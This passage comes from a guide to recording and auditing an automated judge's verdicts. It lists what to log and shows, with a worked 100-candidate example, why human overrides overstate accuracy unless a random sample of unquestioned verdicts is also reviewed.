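- every score and written reason, including those from repeated runs and for rejected candidates
- the judge's role, thresholds and weight, with the date on which someone fixed them
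- each case passed to a person, and each override, with the person's name and reason.

Overrides are useful for finding a judge's faults, but they are a poor measure of its accuracy, because people usually override only the verdicts they check. If experts in the 100-candidate example reviewed only the judge's 15 rejections, they would restore eight good candidates but miss the 13 bad ones it had accepted. The record would show 93 acceptable candidates when only 80 are acceptable. Experts should therefore also review a random sample of the unquestioned verdicts.
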